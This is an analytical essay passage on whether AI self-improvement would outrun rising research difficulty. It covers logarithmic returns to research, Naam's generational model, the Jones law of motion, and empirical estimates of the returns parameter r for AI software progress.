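On the first day of the fast decade, the field solves problems a thousand times as quickly as before. By the end of the first year, the total amount of research done has grown 21-fold, and the field is solving problems only about 48 times as quickly as before the speed-up. By the end of the decade, it is solving them five times as quickly. The field solves 19% of the problems over the decade, including 11% in the first year. In a second decade at the same research speed, it would solve only another 2.5%. After about fifty years of research at a thousand times the old speed, the field would be solving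 problems no faster than it did before the speed-up.

Observers could misread this pattern both early and late. In the first year it would look like an explosion, and forecasters who extended the curve would expect researchers to solve every problem within a decade. Ten years later it would look like a stall, although researchers were working as fast as ever and had solved more problems than in centuries of ordinary progress.

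The share of problems solved grows much more slowly than the speed of research. In the 12-order example, ten years of research at a hundred times today's rate would solve 11% of the problems, and ten years at a million times today's rate would solve 44%.

### Evidence that growing effort brings steady results

If returns to research are logarithmic, each doubling of total effort solves the same number of problems. A field whose total effort doubles every 20 years would then solve that number every 20 years. Exponentially growing effort should therefore produce results at a steady rate, and people can check this without knowing how hard any problem is.

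The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the opposite direction in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, and deduced that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt started from the theory and found Rescher's work only afterwards, so the two arguments support each other.

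They explain the pattern differently, though. Rescher (1996) argues in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* that each generation of scientific instruments makes only a limited number of major discoveries possible. Once scientists have made those, they need equipment roughly ten times more powerful, and usually far more expensive. If that is the main reason for diminishing returns, AI that only thinks faster would gain less than in the illustration, because it would also need better telescopes and accelerators.

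*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people in a field with the number of first-rate contributors. The data fitted the law except in the early phases of each discipline, though the returns fluctuated strongly.

Drug development is the best-known modern case. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950, according to a paper summarised in the *Scientific American* blog post *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Yet new drugs kept arriving because spending grew so much. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007.

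The law predicts this, but Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy drugs may not fully explain it. Counting approvals is also a crude way to measure progress. Half of the drugs on the 2025 list were for rare diseases, and a minor improvement counts as much as a cure.

Attempts to measure knowledge as a whole are less convincing. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. The number of publications grew exponentially, but an index of knowledge based on the structure of citations grew linearly. However, because the index is the difference between two entropies, it can never exceed the logarithm of the number of papers. That limit rises linearly when the number of papers grows exponentially, so the index could not have grown exponentially for long, whatever scientists had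 discovered.

Rescher's later work has a similar weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains that he takes knowledge to be the logarithm of the available information, which makes knowledge grow slowly almost by definition. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects to his use of citations to measure importance, because authors may cite a fashionable theory many times to discredit it.

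*Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) counts the different concepts in equal-sized samples of article titles instead of using citations. The range of concepts grew only a few times over while the number of articles grew a hundredfold or more. But the number of topics scientists write about is a loose guide to how many problems they solve.

Taken together, the evidence is good that returns diminish steeply. It is much weaker on whether they are exactly logarithmic.

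### How much one doubling of effort achieves

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that problems differ less than people think in how well they respond to extra work. Kwa defines tractability as the share of a problem that one doubling of effort would solve on average, or the chance of solving it if it can't be partly solved. He takes 10% as typical. Few problems are ten times more tractable than that, since a single doubling would solve them completely. For a problem ten times less tractable, even a thousandfold increase in effort, about ten doublings, would give only a 10% chance of success. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that on most things that are possible at all, such as starting a colony on Mars or solving the Riemann hypothesis.

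If he is right, most problems lie between 1% and 100% per doubling. That range is narrow enough to help a charity choose between causes, but too wide to settle how many problems AI would solve. The fast decade amounts to 7.65 doublings. If each doubling solves 10% of the problems still open, the decade solves about 55% of them. At 1% per doubling, it solves about 7%. The 12-order illustration, at 2.5% per doubling, falls well inside Kwa's range.

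A commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. To a large extent he was, because the narrow range follows from logarithmic returns, and Kwa sets aside the cases where returns aren't logarithmic. Some jobs need a fixed amount of work, such as hauling away a heap of rubbish. Some problems may be impossible, and nobody has a plan for solving others, like teleportation. Cotton-Barratt replied that logarithmic returns are "essentially an ignorance prior", which people should drop when they have better information. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, it was clear that raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference.

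Kwa also cites the history of mathematical conjectures. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal finds that mathematicians settle a constant percentage of the remaining notable conjectures each year, with half still open after about 117 years. Since the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially, Kwa infers that returns to effort are roughly logarithmic.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, show why this inference is unreliable. They studied 144 conjectures and estimated that mathematicians settle about 1% of the open ones each year. If the number of mathematicians doubles every 35 years, each doubling of effort settles about 30% of the conjectures, and the fast decade would settle more than 90%. But they also found that the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the world's population, which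 they use as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. Effort per conjecture may therefore have hardly grown, and if so, a constant rate of proof would not be evidence of diminishing returns. Lists of famous conjectures also omit many that mathematicians solved quickly. Hisano and Sornette conclude that it is impossible to determine the true distribution of difficulty from the data.

### Where the assumptions fail

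In the early phases of the fields that Wagner-Döbler studied, results grew with the square root of effort, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. Under a square-root law, the fast decade would solve about 138 times as many problems as an ordinary one, instead of 29 times. This matters for AI research, parts of which are only a few years old. The returns from a young field may also be a poor guide to its returns once it matures.

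Average results can hide a group of extremely hard problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when language models make many attempts at each of 128 maths problems. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has only a 0.5% chance of failing 50 times in a row. But the average over all the problems improves far more slowly, because a few have such low success rates that they remain unsolved after thousands of attempts. The paper proves that this happens when the distribution of success rates follows a power law near zero, which amounts to the thick tail in Cotton-Barratt's Pareto model.

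The result shows how a mixture of problems can make overall progress slow, even though repeated attempts quickly solve each problem once it is within reach. It doesn't show how common very hard problems are in science. The models also made their attempts independently, whereas researchers learn from failure.

The value of discoveries can also have a thick tail, with one worth far more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields like this because the number of problems solved is a poor measure of the value gained. An AI that solved only 19 out of 100 problems might or might not have solved the most valuable one.

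**Solutions that make other problems easier.** Difficulties are fixed in the model, but in practice new techniques lower them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that other important problems were solved with related techniques within days of one influential AI result in mathematics. If a new method made every open problem in the illustration ten times easier, the share solved in the fast decade would rise from 19% to about 28%. But human discoveries have always made later ones easier, and the record of steady results from growing effort already reflects this. Faster research would do better than the logarithmic pattern only if its discoveries helped one another more than past discoveries did.

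**Better reasoning.** The illustration assumes that AI only adds more ordinary research, but a better researcher may also search more cleverly. Suppose a plan has ten options at every step. A thousand times as much computing then lets a planner look three steps further ahead. If good judgement rules out all but two options at each step, the same increase lets the planner look about ten steps further. The number of steps still grows logarithmically with computing, but each doubling of computing adds more than three times as many.

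Returns can be better than logarithmic when ideas vary enormously in quality and the researcher can recognise the best ones. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of a million ideas is only about one and a half times as far above average as the best of a thousand, but it could be hundreds of times better if the distribution has a thick enough tail. Recognising the best idea may take an experiment, though, and then progress is limited by how fast experiments can be run.

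**Impossible problems.** The model assumes that every problem has a solution. If a quarter of the problems in the illustration have none, researchers solve 14% of the full list in the fast decade instead of 19%. Failing to solve a problem also becomes evidence that it is impossible. Suppose a problem has a 25% chance of being impossible and otherwise lies within the next four orders of magnitude. If it remains unsolved after the fast decade, the chance that it is impossible rises to 44%.

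Rescher believes that every answer raises at least one new question. If so, the list of problems never gets shorter, and most of them could still be open at any future date, even in a civilisation that had cured every disease. The share of unsolved problems is therefore a useful measure of progress only if the list is fixed in advance.

### If effort keeps multiplying

The calculation so far uses a constant thousandfold speed-up. At that rate, the hardest problem in the 12-order illustration would take 50 billion years. If total effort doubled every year instead, the field would solve about 2.5% of the original list each year and finish in 40 years. If total effort doubled every month, the field would finish in 40 months.

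If problems get exponentially harder, that would therefore severely limit what a single jump in research speed could achieve, but it would limit progress only modestly if research effort also grew exponentially. It is unclear whether effort could keep growing for so long. Forty doublings are a trillionfold increase, which no one could achieve just by hiring people and building chips. Much of it would have to come from AI becoming better at research.

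Even with logarithmic returns, solving problems at a steady rate can produce exponential improvement. In his explanation of why manufacturing costs fall with experience, Cotton-Barratt notes that the effects of separate breakthroughs tend to multiply, so two that would each halve the cost will together cut it to a quarter. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes a similar pattern in farming data, where research on crops grew between 6-fold and 24-fold while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year. Each year's 1% took increasing amounts of research, but yields still grew exponentially.

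Suppose the 100 problems in the illustration are ways to make AI more efficient, and each solution cuts the computing AI needs by a tenth. The 19 solutions from the fast decade would then let the same chips do about seven times as much work. If AI does the research, that gain increases the effort available for the remaining 81 problems. The process keeps going only if research ability grows faster than the problems get harder.

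## Calculating whether self-improvement outruns rising difficulty

In the second of his 2014 posts, Ramez Naam tried to work out whether AI's research ability would grow faster than the problems get harder.

### Naam's model of AI generations

In Naam's model, each AI designs the next. Intelligence here means the ability to do AI research, and an AI of intelligence 1 can create an AI of intelligence 2. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the results, which Naam's reader Paul Baumbart calculated in a spreadsheet under several assumptions about difficulty.

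With square difficulty, creating an AI of intelligence x takes x² units of work. The first AI can therefore do four units. Its successor is twice as good at research and can do eight, which is enough for an AI of intelligence 2.83 (the square root of 8). That AI designs one of intelligence 3.36, and the sequence continues with 3.67, 3.83 and 3.91. It approaches 4 but never passes it, because an AI of intelligence 4 can do 16 units, just enough to design another AI of intelligence 4.

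If difficulty rose in proportion to intelligence, each AI would be twice as intelligent as the one before. If difficulty rose with the cube of intelligence, intelligence would level off at 2.83, and if it rose exponentially (as eˣ), at about 3.15. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear rise in difficulty prevents a runaway.

The ceiling comes from two assumptions, one of which is that every AI gets the same fixed amount of effort. An AI of intelligence 4 that worked four times as long could do 64 units of work and design an AI of intelligence 8. Gwern makes this point by asking how much computing each doubling of intelligence takes, rather than how much intelligence a fixed amount of computing adds. The computing needed rises steeply, but a steep rise doesn't imply a ceiling.

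The other assumption is that every AI starts from scratch, but real developers keep their existing code, data and methods. If each AI builds on its predecessor's design, it only has to do the extra work. Going from intelligence 1 to 2 then takes three units of work, the difference between 1² and 2². The second AI can do six more units, bringing the total to ten and intelligence to 3.16. The sequence runs 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and keeps rising.

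Neither change produces an explosion. In both cases intelligence ends up growing roughly linearly, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the last. Naam was right that difficulty rising with the square of intelligence prevents a runaway in this model, but the ceiling comes from how he set the model up.

His first post made a stronger claim, that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to be √2 divided by 2. That would make sense if a team of intelligence 1 could design only an AI of intelligence 1, but in the example the team designed one of intelligence 2. Gwern also points out that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no work.

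Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed with Naam that AI would not race ahead within days or weeks, partly because each round of improvements needs testing. But he expected hardware to improve so much that an AI needing 10,000 computers at first would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. The original machines could then run 100 copies after ten years and 10,000 after twenty. In Naam's model, 100 copies would raise the ceiling from 4 to 400 if their work added up perfectly.

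Better software has the same effect even if nobody builds another chip. When an AI needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Later models of self-improvement start from this fact.

### The Jones law of motion

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology advances. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it applies to AI. The equation is

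dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when the same capability needs half as much computing.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour at work.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and λ is normally at most 1.
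- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". If β is 0, a fixed research staff raises A by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year. If it is 2, they add half as much once A has doubled.

With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. AI that does the research changes this, because the amount of labour then depends on the technology. If C is the computing available to run AI researchers, then L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

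dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) as long as C stays fixed. As A increases, this rate rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if λ/β is below 1. If λ/β equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential.

This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. With human researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ divided by A^β. The growth rate stays constant only if A^β rises as fast as L^λ, which means that A doubles λ/β times each time L doubles. When research effort grows exponentially, the total effort so far doubles as often as L does, so A also doubles λ/β times each time total effort doubles.

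(Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the one used here are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but otherwise their values differ.)

If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, as Naam assumes, then λ = 1 and β = 2, so r is 0.5. Each doubling of effort then yields only half a doubling of intelligence.

Forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over research, because r also describes human research. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual method, which is to check whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. Some of the resulting estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

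Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an influential analysis by the research organisation Forethought, puts both kinds of progress on one scale. It counts a new capability as a doubling of software if the capability raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

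### Comparing the rise in difficulty with the gain in research power

The same condition follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose AI research consists of a series of breakthroughs. Each takes q times as much effort as the one before, and each multiplies research power by m. If the first breakthrough takes a year, the second takes q/m years, because it requires q times as much work and researchers have m times as much power. The third takes (q/m)² years. Each breakthrough takes less time than the one before if m is larger than q, and more time if m is smaller.

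To find r, compare the two growth rates. After the first few breakthroughs, the total effort so far grows about q-fold with each new one, while research power grows m-fold. A q-fold rise is ln q ÷ ln 2 doublings, and an m-fold rise is ln m ÷ ln 2 doublings. Dividing one by the other gives

r = ln m ÷ ln q.

The table shows three cases in which each breakthrough is twice as hard as the last (q = 2). The tenth takes 512 times as much effort as the first.

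| | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.58 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Time for the 1st breakthrough | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time for the 2nd | 1.33 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| Time for the 5th | 3.2 years | 1 year | 5 months |
| Time for the 10th | 13 years | 1 year | 7 weeks |
| Time for all ten | 50 years | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| Research power after ten | 58 times | 1,024 times | about 9,500 times |

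Difficulty rises exponentially at the same rate in all three columns, yet progress slows in the first and keeps accelerating in the third. Exponential difficulty is therefore not enough to stall self-improvement. Self-improvement stalls when each breakthrough adds less research power than the next one needs, so whether it stalls depends on m as well as q.

The illustration with 100 problems spread over 12 orders of magnitude fails this test. Each problem is about 1.32 times as hard as the last, but each solution cuts the computation that AI needs by a tenth, which multiplies research power by only 1.11. So r is about 0.38, and each solution takes about 19% longer than the last. Progress would accelerate only if each solution cut the computation by more than 24%.

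Yudkowsky's 1996 example, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last, is at the other extreme. It requires q to be 1, so that the hundredth doubling takes no more work than the first, which is implausible given the history of chips.

The value of r doesn't depend on what counts as one breakthrough. Splitting each breakthrough in the third column into two equal stages reduces m and q to their square roots, 1.58 and 1.41, but leaves r at 1.32.

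The older essay *Why AI may not foom* has an early version of this test. It rates possible improvements by usefulness and difficulty, ranks them from most to least useful for their difficulty, and divides the list into tiers that each double the quality of the software. Progress is steady if each tier is about twice as hard as the last, and slower than exponential if the difficulty more than doubles.

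Forethought illustrates the same point with AIs that write research papers. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, which lets the same chips run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, each takes three quarters as long as the one before. If that pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

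The test assumes that m and q stay roughly constant. Forethought's theoretical argument for this combines logarithmic returns, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, with the assumption that each idea improves software by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Forethought also cites manufacturing, where costs often fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern that has lasted for decades in some industries.

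The argument makes a constant r a reasonable starting point, but it gives no reason for r to be above 1, because nothing connects how fast ideas get harder with how much each one helps. The manufacturing evidence is also indirect, since much of the improvement there comes from practice rather than research.

### How quickly the doublings speed up or slow down

In the Jones equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, r equals λ, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last at r = 1.2 and 1.15 times as long at r = 0.8.

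Small differences in r compound. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes almost six years at r = 1.2, ten years at r = 1 and about twenty years at r = 0.8. Early on, though, the cases are hard to tell apart, because the first three doublings take 2.6 years at r = 1.2 and 3.5 years at r = 0.8, a gap that noise in measurements of AI progress could easily obscure.

Setting β to 1 is convenient, but it makes an r of 1.2 awkward, because λ must then also be 1.2, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1 instead, as in the comparison of m with q, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8. r determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer, but how quickly they do so also depends on λ and β.

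Forethought's examples use λ = 1 and start with a doubling that takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but progress could still be very rapid for a year or so if it starts fast enough.

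Taken literally, a constant r above 1 means that A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a little under eight years away in the first example, where r = 1.2. According to Ord, probably no one who works on these models expects this to happen. He also shows that the result depends on the form of the equation. If the growth rate of A is proportional to the logarithm of A, then A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if a larger population of AI researchers made each of them slightly more productive. Each cycle of improvement also takes time, which makes a mathematical singularity even harder to reach.

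### Why "exponentially hard" depends on the units of intelligence

Anyone who says that intelligence gets exponentially harder to increase is assuming a scale for measuring it, and the choice of scale can determine whether the claim is true. The Princeton CITP post, for example, compares machine design to chess using a graph of ratings. Chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while their computing power grew exponentially.

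Yet chess ratings are logarithmic, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds grow exponentially, by about 33% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and the graph can't show which one matters for research.

The same ambiguity affects the hard-problems objection. Suppose each extra point on some intelligence scale takes twice as much effort as the last.

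- If research ability is proportional to the number of points, as in Naam's model, going from 10 points to 11 adds only 10%, and going from 100 to 101 adds only 1%. Self-improvement slows almost to nothing.
- If each point multiplies research ability by 2.5, self-improvement accelerates, as in the third column of the table.

Intelligence is "exponentially hard" to increase in both cases. The phrase doesn't settle anything until someone says how much research ability each point adds.

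One way to avoid the problem is to measure AI by how much research it does in a year compared with today's researchers. Both m and q then refer to amounts of research, so changing the intelligence scale doesn't affect them.

The value of r needs similar care. An r above 1 produces acceleration only if doubling the quality of software also doubles the research effort that the AI supplies. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three numbers:

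1. the returns to research, r;
2. the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable;
3. the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1% more efficient.

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is above 1 and the third stays roughly constant. If r is 1.32 but the other two numbers multiply to only 0.6, the product is 0.79 and progress slows. Changing the units of capability raises one of the last two numbers and lowers the other, so the product stays the same.

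If one measure of intelligence reaches infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. Most changes of scale likewise can't create or remove a mathematical singularity, but switching between a scale with a maximum and one without can. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. When the AI becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, that time becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%. A sharp rise in a measure like the average time before a mistake may therefore show only that AI has mastered the tasks in the test.

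### How the balance can shift

Both m and q could change as AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the balance between them with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. This number is the gain in research productivity from an improvement, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If both rates are constant, it equals ln m ÷ ln q. When the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next.

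In Burtsev's basic model, faster research does not by itself change the number. If a company whose breakthroughs follow the first column of the table doubled its research speed from the start, each breakthrough would take half as long, but still 1.33 times as long as the one before. A company can therefore make fast progress without self-amplification. It can also cross the threshold without anyone noticing, because the acceleration is slow at first.

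Some of an improvement's benefit can also be lost before it reaches the next AI, for instance if human reviewers can't keep up with AI-written code. Suppose a breakthrough could multiply research power by 2.5, but only half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) gets through. The effective m is then about 1.58. With q = 2, r falls from 1.32 to 0.66, so progress slows down.

Problems may also get harder more quickly as researchers approach the limits of their current methods. In Burtsev's reference case, the rate at which they get harder has doubled by the time AI is halfway to the limit and risen fivefold by 80% of the way. If the gain from each improvement stayed constant, a reproduction number that began at 2.5 would fall to 1 when AI was 60% of the way to the limit, and progress would stop amplifying itself. A new method could raise the limit and start the process again.

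Forethought, like Chalmers, accepts that there is a ceiling, where r would be zero, but doubts that it lies just above the human level. The first AI that can do all of AI research will probably take far more computing to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for better software. But this doesn't show how steeply difficulty rises on the way to a distant ceiling.

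Ord treats a measured r above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but not as proof, because the measurement covers only existing AI systems and the outcome also depends on what happens beyond that range.

Improvements that spread between companies can make a sustained acceleration possible. Suppose there are two AI companies, each with a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own. If each company's improvements also help the other with a strength of 0.4, the number for the pair is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

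The same reasoning applies to the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in each field of research helps the others and how higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, this happens within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion that also uses more chips and money.

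### Waiting at a single very hard step

Comparing m with q assumes that difficulty rises smoothly, but one breakthrough might be far harder than those around it. If AI can't improve any further without it, the comparison no longer helps, because research power stays constant until someone makes the breakthrough. The wait is then the amount of research needed divided by the rate of research. A breakthrough that would take 10,000 years at today's rate would take ten years at 1,000 times that rate.

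The wait therefore depends heavily on how much research power AI has gained before it reaches the hard step. The next table places the same 10,000-year step at different points in the earlier accelerating case, where q = 2, m = 2.5 and the first breakthrough takes one year.

| Breakthroughs before the hard step | Research power by then | Time taken to get there | Wait at the hard step |
|---|---|---|---|
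| 0 | today's | none | 10,000 years |
| 4 | 39 times today's | 3.0 years | 256 years |
| 8 | about 1,500 times | 4.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 12 | about 60,000 times | 4.7 years | 2 months |

The hard step prevents an intelligence explosion for centuries if it comes early, but hardly anyone would notice it if it came late. Anyone arguing that one great unsolved problem will stop AI progress therefore has to show that the problem is very hard, that it comes before AI has gained much research power, and that there is no way round it.

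AI research can usually advance in several directions at once, which may shorten the delay caused by a hard step. Suppose research power is 1,000 times today's level. Half of it goes to the hard step, and the other half finds enough other improvements to keep doubling the total every year. The hard step then takes just under four years instead of ten.

The wait could also be longer than the simple division suggests, because having a thousand times as many researchers doesn't necessarily make research a thousand times as fast. If λ is 0.5, research goes only about 32 times as fast, and the 10,000-year step takes 316 years. And if the breakthrough depends on an experiment that runs for five years, the wait is at least five years, however much extra thinking is done.

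## Estimating the strength of self-improvement from data

Once AI does the research, the returns to research, r, determine whether each improvement in its software lets it produce the next one faster. Economists estimated similar numbers for older industries long before anyone did so for AI.

### What Moore's law shows

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It compares progress in several fields with the amount of research behind it. In computer chips, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. The pace stayed roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took 18 times as much research at the end of that period as at the start. The growth that each unit of research produced fell by about 7% a year.

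This implies a high value of r, even though it sounds like evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of the number of transistors. Falling research productivity shows that a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

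For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives an r of about 0.3, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Neither figure transfers easily to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. In a software intelligence explosion only the researchers multiply, so the relevant r is lower than it would be if equipment grew with them.

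### Measuring progress and effort

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. It is hard to estimate r because nobody has good figures for either growth rate.

Algorithmic progress is hard to observe because developers keep adding computing power at the same time. Researchers usually estimate how much AI would have improved from the extra computing power alone, and credit the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, that range from 1.5-fold a year in small training runs to 3-fold a year. For the whole process of building a model, the estimates range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, these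 figures imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1. The estimates also depend on knowing how much computing went into each model, which outsiders can mostly only guess for models since 2024.

Research effort is no easier to measure. It includes staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI systems that do research. Its growth rate should be an average of the growth rates of these three inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. But the staff numbers don't separate researchers from salespeople, and there are almost no public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

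The estimate of r also depends on whose research effort is counted. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff growth at leading companies, which was about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year. Using that figure instead would give an r about four times as high from the same record of progress.

An up-to-date estimate is also difficult because the ratio equals r only while progress is steady. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, recent data no longer give r directly, and older data come from a different situation.

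### Estimates from the history of AI research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the most cited recent estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They measured effort in three subfields of AI by counting the different authors who had published in each. Their central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest at 1.89 and computer vision at 1.26.

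All three central values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1, which excludes a fizzle. The older estimates Tadepalli lists don't narrow the range much. A study of computer chess found 0.83, and two Forethought analyses gave a central value of 1.2 and a range of 1 to 4.

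Counting authors could bias the results in either direction. A narrow definition of language-model research leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed to it, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. These errors matter unless both groups grew at the same rate, and there is no reason to assume they did.

Another problem probably biases the estimates upward. Computing power grew very quickly during the years they cover, and some algorithms are useful only with a lot of it, so part of the progress attributed to research may have depended on having more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better ways for a model to use tools, which would bias them downward. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently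 it can operate one.

Chan and colleagues use the three estimates to calculate how fast progress would become if AI did all AI research and nothing else limited it. Starting from a software doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. That calculation uses an average of 1.40 for λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel and is normally at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes almost two years. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about r, but an implausible λ suggests that the data reflect something the equation leaves out, such as growth in computing.

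### How strong the feedback is now

Those estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They conclude that it probably doesn't, but that the gap has been closing.

One estimate multiplies r by two other numbers: how much algorithmic progress improves AI capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research effort. Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, and the estimate sets it to 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on this index, so for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point must raise research effort by at least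 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in 2026, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't established that AI made software engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

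The fourfold figure is a guess by people who use and sell the product, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately. Even if engineers do work four times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs computing for experiments.

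However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. If the total gain was fourfold but each of the first eight points added only 3%, each of the last eight must have added about 15%, which would put the newest models at the threshold.

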